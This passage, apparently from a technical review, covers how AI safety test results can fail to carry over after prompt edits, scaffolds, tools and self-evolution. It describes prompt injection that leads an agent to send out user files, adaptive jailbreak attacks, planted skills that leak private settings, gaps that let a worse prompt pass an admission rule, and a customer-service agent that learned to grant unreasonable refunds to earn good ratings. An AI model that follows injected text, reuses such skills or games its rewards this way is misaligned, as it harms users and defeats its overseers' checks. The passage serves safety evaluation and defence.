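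In this experiment the whole edit was one block, so undoing it restored the old prompt and could not show which sentence was responsible. The procedure also identifies a block as the cause only if the agent keeps at least 60% of the edit's gain in usefulness after the block is undone. An edit made of one block can hardly meet this condition, because undoing it returns usefulness to its original level. A separate set of repair experiments undid single sentences and dropped the 60% condition at this stage.

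The procedure makes at most two repairs per attempt. It can append a ready-made clause, such as one requiring the owner's approval for commitments, or have GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite a block using the failures as input. A repair passes verification if the confirmed failures disappear and usefulness does not fall. All 20 repairs with ready-made clauses failed verification. If the procedure identifies no block as the cause, this kind of repair may leave the prompt unchanged, which could explain why some of these repairs failed.

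Rewriting worked better. The repair experiments used a harsher *stress* edit, which told the assistant to empty the inbox, share requested mailbox details and ask no further questions. With this edit, GPT-5.6 Luna committed violations in 9 of 84 attack runs. After one rewrite, it committed none and safely completed all 87 tasks, up from 78. A handwritten rule about the owner's authority did equally well, so the automated repair had no measurable advantage over careful drafting on this test.

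The 84 runs repeat only 28 attacks, and zero violations in 28 independent trials would give a 95% upper bound of about 10% on the violation rate. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the repair and also helped judge the results.

The team also copied a repair made for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, unchanged, to Qwen3-14B and tested it against stronger attacks. Violations fell from 58 to 15 of 84 attack runs, which still left a violation rate of 18%, and safely completed tasks rose from 17 to 56 of 87. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the repaired assistant failed the one task that the owner had authorised.

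### The admission rule and its gaps

A repaired prompt must still pass a separate admission test. The assistant must complete at least five runs with each version. The test sorts violations into five categories: unauthorised disclosure, privacy oversharing, misleading reports, unauthorised commitments and confusion about sources. The repaired prompt's violation rate in its worst category must be at most 10% and no higher than the old prompt's rate in its own worst category. A confirmed failure on a case labelled as unauthorised disclosure blocks the attempt, even if a repair has fixed it. The repaired prompt must also be at least as useful as the old one, or almost as successful and clearly cheaper to run. If no attempt passes, the old prompt stays in use.

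Because the rule compares only the worst categories, another category can get much worse unnoticed. Suppose each version completes 100 runs:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised commitments | 8 | 7 |
| Misleading reports | 1 | 6 |
| Runs without a violation | 91 | 87 |
| Runs in which the assistant asks for confirmation | 100 | 0 |

The worst rate falls from 8% to 7%, so the new prompt passes the risk test, even though misleading reports are six times as common and violations have risen from 9 to 13. The usefulness score gives one point for each successful run without a violation, but it also subtracts 0.05 for each run in which the assistant asks for confirmation. Because the assistant has stopped asking, average usefulness rises from 0.91 − 0.05 = 0.86 to 0.87, with cost and delay unchanged, and the new prompt passes.

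The rule also treats measured rates as exact. Pei and colleagues call their thresholds empirical and claim no statistical guarantee. They admitted the repair for GPT-5.6 Luna after running each of the 16 development cases once. Sixteen runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 17%, at 95% confidence. A candidate that violates the rules in 10% of runs has an 18.5% chance of completing 16 runs without a violation. If a developer submits it four times, the chance that at least one attempt has no violations is about 56%.

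In the main admission experiment, the team tried the autonomy and stress edits up to four times each on three models. The procedure rejected 20 of 21 attempts, 12 for risk and 8 for lack of usefulness. Because the attempts repeated the same two risky edits, this result doesn't show how well the procedure would detect 20 different bad updates. It did protect Qwen3-14B, which committed 21 violations in 140 attack runs with the old prompt, 39 with the autonomy edit and 55 with the stress edit.

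The other decisions show how much chance may matter. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the edits led to at most one violation in 140 runs, yet the procedure rejected all eight attempts, seven for lack of usefulness. For the autonomy edit, the final usefulness scores were 0.948 and 0.949. Four extra trials on the same model, with fewer cases and no model-based judge, all ended in admission. The only edit to pass in the main experiment, the autonomy edit on GPT-5.6 Luna, later scored slightly worse than the old prompt, with usefulness of 0.938 against 0.948 and one violation against none.

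*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a test with confidence intervals, which could classify such close results as inconclusive. Detecting a ten-point drop in the success rate with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 10% chance of missing the drop takes about 100 runs per scenario. Bhardwaj estimates that this would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for 50 scenarios, at $5 to $15 per run. Stopping as soon as there was enough evidence cut the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments, but even the reduced cost is high for an edit that takes minutes to write.

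### Grok's prompt changes in 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed its system prompt to direct a particular response on a political topic, according to a company statement quoted by VentureBeat. Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, because every reply depended on the altered prompt. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the problem ended after a few hours. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process, and promised stricter checks, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of its prompts. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

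In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had recently edited the public prompt to tell Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims (Fortune, 2025). But xAI said a code update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had caused the posts by adding outdated instructions to the prompt. The company noticed the bad replies the next morning and switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m., after the update had been live for 16 hours.

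xAI tested the instructions to find the cause and singled out three lines, which Willison (2025) quotes. One told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. The other two, which look harmless, told it to reflect the tone and context of a post and to reply like a human. xAI found that these instructions led Grok to reinforce hate speech in threads that already contained it. As in Rodríguez Salgado's experiment, the effect of an ordinary instruction depended on what came before it in the conversation. xAI gave no figures for these tests, and the public edit also encouraged politically incorrect replies, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

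Publishing the prompt did not expose the July fault, because the harmful lines entered through code. A reviewer needs to see the full text the model receives after the software has assembled it, and a register of changes would have to record that text too. Finding a single cause is also harder when a new scaffold changes the prompt and the tools at the same time.

If the model, tools and traffic have not changed, restoring the exact old prompt restores the configuration that the developer tested, so the old certificate applies again. Restoring a prompt can take minutes, whereas OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o took about 24 hours. In xAI's 16-hour incident in July, though, most of that time passed before the company switched the bot off. Restoring a prompt also cannot undo actions an agent has already taken, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger.

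Because prompts are quick to change, developers also use them for repairs, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A week after the July incident, Willison (2025) quoted another xAI statement, this one about its newest model, Grok 4. According to the statement, when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI responded by editing the prompts again.

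## Adding tools and scaffolding to a model that has already been tested

A developer can take a model that its maker tested as a chatbot and turn it into an agent without changing the weights. She does this by putting the model inside a *scaffold*, which consists of prompts, code and control flow, usually with tools attached. This is a much larger change than editing a prompt. The bare model is then the incumbent and the agent is the candidate.

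### Five chemistry agents on four models

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested five published scaffolds for scientific work, each on four OpenAI models. Every agent and every bare model received the same 50 requests for ways to make a chemical compound more harmful, three times each. A request counted as a failure if at least one of the three answers was harmful. GPT-5.5, one of the models under test, judged the answers. The table gives the share of requests that failed when sent as written, with no attempt to trick the model.

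| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

Adding DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's failed requests from one to 36, so at least 35 of the failures are new. Adding STELLA changed almost nothing, but that is weak evidence that it preserves safety, because one failure in 50 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%, at 95% confidence. Most of the small differences in the table are only one or two requests.

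The measured size of a change also depends on whether the tester counts failed requests or harmful answers. DrugAgent on GPT-5.2 failed on 72% of requests, but 50% of its individual answers were harmful. In one reworded version of the test, STELLA on GPT-5.6-Luna gave fewer harmful answers than the bare model but failed on more requests.

A scaffold can raise or lower a model's general ability without moving its safety in the same direction. On a set of hard science questions, STELLA raised GPT-5.2's score from 62% to 76%, while DrugAgent lowered it to 28%. DrugAgent also made GPT-5.2 much more willing to help with harmful questions. With GPT-6-Luna, DrugAgent reduced explicit refusals from 46% of answers to about 9%, but harmful answers remained rare. Lee and colleagues could not tell what was in the answers that were neither refusals nor harmful. If the agent was failing for technical reasons,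 a more capable model might give harmful answers.

The team also tried an adaptive attack, in which software keeps rewording a request based on the model's earlier answers. The attack seldom worked on the three newer models alone, but it worked more often, in most cases much more often, when they ran inside any of the five scaffolds. Results were mixed on GPT-5.2, which was already vulnerable. Most of the added vulnerability remained when the team switched off the tools or the memory in two of the scaffolds. This suggests that tools were not the main source, although one of the two scaffolds kept its code interpreter, and removing a component also disrupts the rest of the workflow.

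### Three scaffolds and 60,112 evaluations

The largest study of the question found much smaller effects for two common designs. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models from six companies, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on four benchmarks:

- BBQ, 800 multiple-choice questions that invite answers based on social stereotypes
- TruthfulQA, 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions
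- 500 multiple-choice opinion questions in which the user has already hinted at the preferred answer, to measure sycophancy
- 500 requests from XSTest and OR-Bench, of which the model should refuse 125 and answer 375

Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In *ReAct*, the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools, which here were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt. In the *multi-agent* scaffold, a second copy of the model (the *critic*) is told to check the first copy's draft for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first copy may then revise its answer once. *Map-reduce* splits the question into sub-questions, sends each to a separate call of the model (a *worker*), and combines their answers in a final call.

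| | Safe answers | Change, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 |

Before collecting the data, Gringras declared that a change of less than two points either way would count as no practical difference. The 90% intervals for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold both lie inside those limits. This is stronger evidence than a failure to find a difference, which could just mean the sample was too small. But the result is for the average over all the models and benchmarks, and for single benchmarks only four of the twelve comparisons met the same standard.

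The multi-agent average of −0.8 combines much larger gains and losses. TruthfulQA scores rose by 4.1 points, while accuracy on BBQ questions where the passage states the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The instructions for reviewing the draft may explain the drop. A further experiment changed only those instructions and kept the number of model calls the same. Strongly worded instructions to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy by 2 to 22 points in all six models, largely because the models began to answer "cannot be determined" even when the passage stated the answer. The prompts inside a scaffold can therefore matter more than its architecture.

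Map-reduce also affected models in opposite directions. The share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49% to 32% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11% to 30% for Llama 4, while the average over five models changed by 0.4 points. Such averages can hide new failures, which matter for a certificate even when other items improve. Across 46,354 paired answers, including a control set of factual questions, 14.8% changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. On the control set under map-reduce, 30.9% of items switched, but the net change was under one point. Some of this switching must come from models answering the same question differently when asked again.

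Claude Opus 4.6 was also the main model that Gringras used to build the test software. Without its results, the map-reduce loss shrinks to 5.6 points.

### Question format and the map-reduce loss

Map-reduce could lower a model's score without changing how safely the model behaves, because the answer options usually get lost when the scaffold splits up a multiple-choice question. In a sample of logged runs, Gringras found option markers in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. The workers were answering open questions, and the final call, which had access to the options again, had to turn their answers into a choice.

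To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them, and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models. Claude Opus 4.6 had given 189 safe answers when asked directly and 157 under map-reduce. Restoring the options raised this to 186, recovering 91% of the loss. The recovery was 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2, 40% for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama 4, so how much of the loss the missing options explain depends on the model. The added note also changed the workers' instructions, so even the recovered share is not purely an effect of format.

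A separate experiment measured how much format alone changes a score. Five models answered 220 items both with and without answer options.

| | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

This experiment cannot explain the map-reduce loss, because every call in it included the whole question. The open versions also scored higher on the safety benchmarks, whereas workers without options lowered scores.

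The two versions of an item measure slightly different behaviours. A multiple-choice sycophancy question shows the model the flattering answer, while an open question leaves the model to write its own. On MMLU the options help, probably because recognising a correct answer is easier than recalling it. The scoring also differs, because a program reads the chosen letter but a language model has to judge an open answer and may be more lenient or stricter. Gringras did not separate these causes and attributes the gap between formats to the measurement as a whole, not to a change in the models' underlying safety. Of the five models, GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic on multiple choice, but Claude Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic on open questions.

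A tester might certify a bare model on multiple-choice questions, then run the same benchmark through a scaffold that drops the answer options. The carry-over inequality no longer applies because dropping the options changes what counts as a failure, and the tester may not notice this change.

### Why one study finds large losses and the other mostly small ones

The two studies measure different things. Lee and colleagues count harmful help with chemistry, while Gringras mostly counts biased, false or flattering answers. Only 125 of Gringras's 2,617 items, under 5%, are requests that a model ought to refuse. With map-reduce, Llama 4's refusal rate on those requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. Yet scores on the benchmark that contains them rose by 8.4 points on average, because models that had been refusing too many harmless requests refused fewer of them. A developer who read only the combined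 score would therefore have missed the drop in Llama 4's refusals of harmful requests.

The scaffolds differ as well. The chemistry agents have specialised software and long instructions for scientific work. Gringras's ReAct agent had three tools that could not affect anything outside the conversation, and it called one in only about a quarter of its runs, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that can browse the web or spend money.

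Part of the contrast comes from how each paper summarises its data. The 70-point rise for DrugAgent on GPT-5.2 is the largest of the 20 changes that can be calculated from the chemistry table. Their mean is 9.5 points, but their median is one point. Gringras's headline figures are averages, and the scores of some individual models changed by more than 15 points. Both sets of results suggest that a scaffold often has little effect and occasionally a large one. Nobody has yet found a way to predict which from the scaffold or the bare model.

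### Adding only a tool

Neither study isolates the effect of a tool, since every scaffold also brings new prompts and extra calls. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, came closer by adding the pieces one at a time. They gave eight open-weight models harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs each task with the software functions needed to carry it out. The averages below weight the eight models equally.

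| Condition | Average refusal rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation, no tools | 92% | 73–100% |
| System prompt that encourages tool use, but no tools | 94% | 81–99% |
| Tools visible, model told to answer in words | 69% | 40–85% |
| Tools visible, model told to carry out the task | 53% | 10–79% |

Wording the system prompt for an agent made no consistent difference to refusals. Making the tools visible lowered refusals in all eight models, even though the models were instructed to reply in words. The system prompt in that condition still asked for tool calls, which contradicted the instruction, so the researchers ran another version without that request. The refusal rate in that version averaged 77%, well below the 92% in ordinary conversation.

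The models' internal activations still indicated that the requests were harmful. The team could read this signal about as well when the models had tools as when they didn't, but with tools the models refused only when the signal was considerably stronger.

The comparison is weaker because the scoring method also changed when tools were added. A language model judged the replies in the two conditions without tools, while a program checked for calls to the relevant functions in the conditions with tools. The program could therefore count a model as refusing when it helped in words without making a call, or as complying when it made a call and went no further. The experiment also provided exactly the tools that the harmful tasks needed.

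Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, used more benign tools and the same judge throughout. They gave 11 models harmful requests paired with images, with and without tools for zooming in, labelling objects, reading text and running code on the image. With tools, every model failed to refuse a larger share of requests on all three benchmarks, with an average increase of 5.7 percentage points. GPT-5.4's share rose from 14.6% to 16.8%, and GLM-5V-Turbo's from 38.7% to 51.3%.

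Two checks suggest that tool use itself raises the failure rate. In the first, the model had only a zoom tool, which was either real or a fake that returned the original picture. The failure rate was about 34% with either version, so what the tool showed the model hardly mattered. The second check varied the prompt and the tools separately on five proprietary models. Adding tools raised the failure rate by about four points under both prompts, while changing the prompt moved it by half a point at most.

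Takehi and colleagues suspect that the original request loses prominence as tool results accumulate. Repeating the request and image just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6%. They also found that failures became more common with each additional tool call, but this is weaker evidence for their explanation because a model that refuses at once has no reason to call a tool.

These results are another reason for the shop to repeat its old tests with the refund tool attached, since a new tool can weaken refusals of requests that have nothing to do with money. If an agent builds its own tools, the shop needs to repeat the tests even though nobody there decided to add a tool. The tests must examine the agent's tool calls as well as its replies, because in the experiments of *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of the harmful tool calls that went through were accompanied by a written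 refusal.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It combined the abilities of an earlier product that researched questions over many steps and another that operated a web browser, and added a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive. The weights also changed, because the agent ran on a new model related to OpenAI's earlier o3. The release therefore made several updates at once, and the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) only partly separates their effects.

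In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. OpenAI thought these attacks could do more damage than in earlier products because this agent could use more tools at the same time. For example, an instruction on a web page might lead the agent to send out a file from the user's storage.

Among other measures, the company trained the model further to ignore such instructions, refuse certain tasks, and ask before making a purchase or sending an email. The agent ignored irrelevant instructions in the visual browser in 95% of test cases, compared with 89% for the earlier browsing product based on o3. But when an attack required it to fetch private data, it resisted in 67% of cases, compared with 75% for the older product, and it correctly refused risky financial tasks such as account transfers in 89%, compared with 98%. A developer who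 relied on the older product's results would have overestimated the new agent's safety on these last two tests.

OpenAI also decided to treat the agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached this level and called the decision precautionary. It reasoned that earlier models had already been close to the threshold and that a series of small improvements could take a model past it. Small changes can also add up unnoticed whenever each version is compared only with the one before it. Ten updates that each add half a percentage point to a failure rate raise it by five points in total, even though each increase looks harmless on its own.

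The clearest evidence that tools had an effect came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested a version of the agent without the usual refusals. The agent did about as well as o3 on tasks that gained little from finding and combining sources, and better on tasks that gained a lot. It correctly answered four of ten expert questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. There were only ten questions, though, and SecureBio had picked ones that o3 usually got wrong, which favours the agent. In OpenAI's tests of cyber-attacks and AI research, the agent did about as well as o3.

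SecureBio also ran into the problem that this kind of testing is meant to address, because the agent apparently changed partway through. It stopped running long chains of searches and began to answer after one short step of reasoning, and its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. Those scores came from a different configuration than the one SecureBio had set out to test.

The High classification required stronger safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse to help with biological weapons and added two automated monitors, which check users' messages, tool calls and final answers. According to AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, this was the first time OpenAI relied on safeguards to argue that a model was safe. OpenAI later applied the same precautionary classification to gpt-5-thinking.

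Other safeguards were restrictions that a later update could lift. At launch, OpenAI switched off the agent's memory and limited the terminal's network access to reduce the risk from prompt injections. It reserved the right to revisit both decisions. Restoring memory or widening network access would need no new training, but it would remove a condition OpenAI relied on when it judged the agent safe to release.

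## Agents that update their own weights, memory, tools and workflow

A *self-evolving agent* changes itself while it works, using its tasks and the feedback on them to save notes, write tools, retrain its model or rearrange its steps. People made the updates in the earlier sections and could at least decide when to test them, but an agent's update to itself may take effect before anyone has read it.

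### One study of four kinds of self-made update

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or *workflow* (the sequence in which software calls the model and combines its answers) in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. Several experiments used RedCode-Gen, a benchmark of requests for harmful code. "Attack success" is the share of those requests for which the agent produced harmful code.

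| What changed | Agent | How it changed | Safety test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, built on small Qwen2.5 models | Trained on coding problems it invented | Harmful requests, including RedCode-Gen for some models | Every model became less safe |
| Weights | SEAgent, which operates a computer | Trained on tasks built around its recent failures | Risky computer tasks | Less safe in most risk categories |
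| Memory | SE-Agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B | Saved strategies from three rounds of software tasks | RedCode-Gen | Refusals 99.4% → 54.4%, attack success 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Memory | Seven models with a store of past cases | Researchers wrote the past cases | 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance | Unsafe answers 0% → about 72% |
| Tools | Eight models | Wrote a tool for one task and could reuse it on a riskier one | 25 pairs of tasks | 65.5% unsafe on average |
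| Tools | Six models | Turned public code projects into tools | 371 projects with hidden malicious code | Refused 0.3–7.3% |
| Workflow | AFlow on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Searched for the workflow with the best coding score | RedCode-Gen | Refusals 36.3% → 5.6%, attack success 54.4% → 83.1% |

The workflow experiment is the easiest to interpret because the model, the harmful requests and the generation settings were the same before and after. AFlow began with a single call to the model and searched for 20 rounds for a workflow that solved more ordinary programming exercises. The best one wrote three drafts and then chose among them. Attack success rose by 28.7 percentage points. The new workflow must account for that increase, so the second term of the carry-over inequality is at least 28.7%.

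Shao and colleagues found that the selection step in the new workflow tended to prefer the more detailed draft, although nothing in the workflow looks dangerous. In one case, the step passed over a draft that only printed a simulated message and chose one that contacted an attacker's server. A rough calculation suggests how large the effect could be. If the model refused each draft independently 36.3% of the time, and the selection step always preferred a draft that complied, refusals would fall to 0.363³, or 4.8%. The measured rate was 5.6%. Drafts for the same request are not really independent, especially at the low temperature used here, so other parts of the workflow may also have contributed to the drop.

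AFlow and SE-Agent ran on different models, so their results can't establish whether workflow changes do more damage than memory changes. Attack success rose by 28.7 points after the workflow change and by 20.0 points after the memory change. The workflow agent also lost a larger share of its refusals (85% against 45%), but the memory agent lost more in percentage points (45.0 against 30.7). The workflow agent refused only 36.3% of requests before the change, so it could not have lost 45 points.

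Other rows of the table are even harder to compare. The tool experiments have no figure from before the update. In the main memory experiment, the researchers wrote the misleading past cases themselves, so it measured how models use a bad memory, not how often they form one. The Absolute-Zero agents mostly started from base models, which have had little safety training to lose. But Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had trained for safety, also became less safe after training on tasks generated by the AgentGen method.

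The timing of the damage differed too. Absolute-Zero's safety declined gradually over 200 training steps, while the safety of a customer-service agent on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which built up its memory through simulated conversations, stayed stable for 50 rounds and then collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The researchers used only ten test questions at each point, but the example shows how quickly test results for an agent with memory can go out of date.

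Simple repairs only partly restored refusals. Telling the memory agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to AFlow's selection step raised AFlow's rate from 5.6% to 13.1%.

### Repeating the tests on newer models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeats the memory and tool experiments on 11 newer models. Averaged over the four fields, misleading memories raised GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers from 10% to 62.5% and Gemini-3-Pro's from 12.5% to 77.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers with or without the misleading memories.

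The effect was clearest in customer service. Ten of the 11 models gave no unsafe answers without memories, and ten were unsafe in at least 90% of cases with them. The sales results are less convincing, because the models were unsafe in 48% of cases on average even without memories. Shao and colleagues, by contrast, had found no unsafe answers without memory in any field. Each field seems to contain only ten cases, so one answer changes a model's rate by ten percentage points.

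In the tool experiments, agents reused a stored tool unsafely in 24% to 56% of cases and accepted 82% to 95% of the malicious projects. The reported rate before self-evolution is zero, but at least for reused tools this is true by definition, since an agent with no stored tools cannot reuse one.

A safety reminder in the prompt cut acceptance of malicious projects to about 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Pro, but left it at 87% for Kimi-K2. In the memory experiment, a similar reminder lowered GPT-5.2's unsafe answers from 100% to 0% in sales, but they stayed at 100% in customer service. A fix that works for one model or task therefore may not work for another.

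### Unsafe updates that lie dormant

A stored update may have no effect until a later task retrieves it. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this with *skills*, which are written procedures that an agent saves for later use. In their example, a user asks a coding agent for a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address, and tells the agent to save the script as the standard setup. Many tasks later, somebody asks only for the standard setup, and the agent installs the same script. Without the saved skill, the agent handles the second request safely.

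The experiment used 25 sequences of 21 tasks each. Blocks of three malicious tasks alternated with blocks of three related harmless ones, and the agent could revise its skills after each block. The last three tasks were harmless and ran in a new session. The researchers erased everything between tasks except the skill library, so earlier tasks could influence later ones only through it. They tested 21 combinations of four agent products, including Claude Code and Codex, with several methods for writing the skills. All ran on the model MiniMax-M2.7.

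All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills. In the final session, 19 retrieved one and 15 did harm (14 when a second model judged the results). On average, the agents did harm in 13.1% of the final tasks. When the researchers replaced the malicious blocks with harmless ones, the rate fell to 1.5%, so most of this harm began with a malicious user, whereas AFlow lost refusals without an attacker.

The six combinations that did no harm in the final session may still be unsafe. No harm in 75 tasks is compatible with a true harm rate of up to 3.9%, and the real uncertainty is greater because the tasks came in groups of three. One of the six, the agent OpenClaw with the SkillOpt method, had saved broadly worded unsafe skills but never looked them up in the final session, so it would have passed a test of behaviour alone. It could start using those skills if the way it searches its library changed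 or it received a new kind of request.

Mao and colleagues propose SafeEvolve, which removes unsafe passages when the agent writes a skill and retires skills that later lead to harm. On OpenClaw, with two skill-writing methods, it reduced harm in the final session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also reduced completion of harmless tasks from 53.3% to 40.7%. A gentler version reached 5.3% harm and 52.0% completion. SecureClaw, an existing rule-based product, did better than the gentler version on both measures, with 4.7% harm and 60.0% completion. However, agents using SecureClaw still retrieved unsafe skills in 24.7% of the final tasks, compared with 11.3% for the gentler SafeEvolve, so more unsafe skills that had not yet caused harm remained available to them.

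Deleting a bad skill may not remove its influence, because the agent may already have derived other skills from it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing these derived skills, or on whether a repair lasts once the agent resumes learning. Proving a repair takes more testing than proving a weakness, which requires only one successful attack. The tester has to check every later point at which the bad skill's stored influence could return.

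### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Several research groups propose a single statistical test for every update to an agent that can change any part of itself. The test compares the results of the agent before and after the update, regardless of what changed or how. Without such a test, developers would need a separate checking procedure for each part.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a 2003 design, is a program that rewrites itself only after formally proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are very hard to obtain for complex learning systems. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The agent may produce a candidate rewrite by any means. The checking software then freezes the current version, the candidate and the scoring rule, reserves part of the error budget for this attempt, and runs both versions on fresh cases.

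The test works like the gambler's bets in the first section, except that she now stakes a fixed fraction λ of her money on the candidate each time. If *x*ᵢ is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on case *i*, a number between −1 and 1, she holds

*E*ₙ = (1 + λ*x*₁)(1 + λ*x*₂) … (1 + λ*x*ₙ)

coins after *n* cases. The software adopts the candidate if she reaches 1/α coins, which has a probability of at most α if the candidate is no improvement. Otherwise it keeps the incumbent. It uses a different α for each attempt, and the values add up to no more than the total budget δ. The probability of *ever* adopting an update that is not an improvement is therefore at most δ.

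The guarantee holds only if the agent cannot alter the scoring, the test cases or the record of the budget, and the objective stays the same. It does not limit how harmful a wrongly adopted update might be, or ensure that any good update will pass.

Wu and colleagues first tried the method on a small numerical problem where they knew the true quality of every version. A system that adopted whatever looked better on eight cases made at least one mistaken adoption in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine made none and ended with a slightly higher score, 77.7% against 75.8%, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. Applying an ordinary 5% test to each update also led to no mistaken adoptions, with fewer comparisons than the Statistical Gödel Machine.

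In a second simulation, mistaken adoptions occurred in up to 0.20% of runs with the shared budget and up to 3.95% with separate 5% tests. Nearly all of the difference came from updates that had no effect. The shared budget also lowered final scores because it blocked more good updates. Wu and colleagues then applied the full procedure to two attempts at training an image classifier. In the first, only the candidate was right on 3,941 of 25,000 draws and only the incumbent on 954, so the software adopted the candidate. In the second, the counts were 401 and 405, so it kept the incumbent. They treat the training runs before these two as exploratory.

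### Working out the error budget

Suppose the shop lets its agent update itself. It accepts a 5% chance in total of ever approving a version that fails on more than 1% of requests. It doesn't know how many updates there will be, so it gives each one the share

1 / ((*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)), for *k* = 0, 1, 2, …

These shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. Each equals 1/(*k* + 1) − 1/(*k* + 2), so the first *m* shares add up to 1 − 1/(*m* + 1), which never reaches 1. Wu and colleagues use the same series but number it from 1.

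To approve an update, the shop needs *n* trials without a failure, where *n* is large enough that 0.99ⁿ is at most 5% of the share. The last column below shows how often a good candidate, which fails on 0.1% of requests, would complete that many trials without a failure.

| Update | Share of the budget | Allowed error | Clean trials needed | Chance that the good candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
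| 1st | 1/2 | 2.5% | 368 | 69% |
| 10th | 1/110 | 0.045% | 766 | 46% |
| 100th | 1/10,100 | 0.0005% | 1,216 | 30% |
| 1,000th | 1/1,001,000 | 0.000005% | 1,673 | 19% |

An ordinary 95% test needs 299 clean trials every time. The figures in the table also assume that the shop fixes the number of trials in advance. To check results as they come in, it would need about 1,060 trials for the first update and 1,490 for the tenth, under the betting formula from the first section. Rejected updates also use up their shares, so an agent that proposes many poor updates makes it harder for its later good ones to pass.

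### The objection that approvals become ever harder

Statisticians call this problem *alpha-death*. An agent that improves for long enough may face a test so strict that no realistic update can pass. Wu and colleagues calculated how often their test would detect an improvement of a fixed size using at most 512 cases. It would do so 28.7% of the time with an allowed error of 5%, but only 4.6% of the time with the stricter allowed error for the tenth update. At that stricter level, no test limited to 512 cases could detect the improvement more than 14.6% of the time. They also proved that if the evidence from each test has a fixed maximum strength, the expected number of approvals is finite, even if the agent runs forever.

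The required number of trials grows slowly. It roughly doubles between the first update and the tenth, then rises by less than 60% between the tenth and the hundredth. The proof does not apply if later tests can gather more evidence than earlier ones. A shop that knows it will make exactly ten updates can give each an equal share, which requires 528 clean trials per update and about 5,300 in total, compared with about 6,200 under the declining shares. It could also start a new budget each year, but the 5% would then apply to each year separately.

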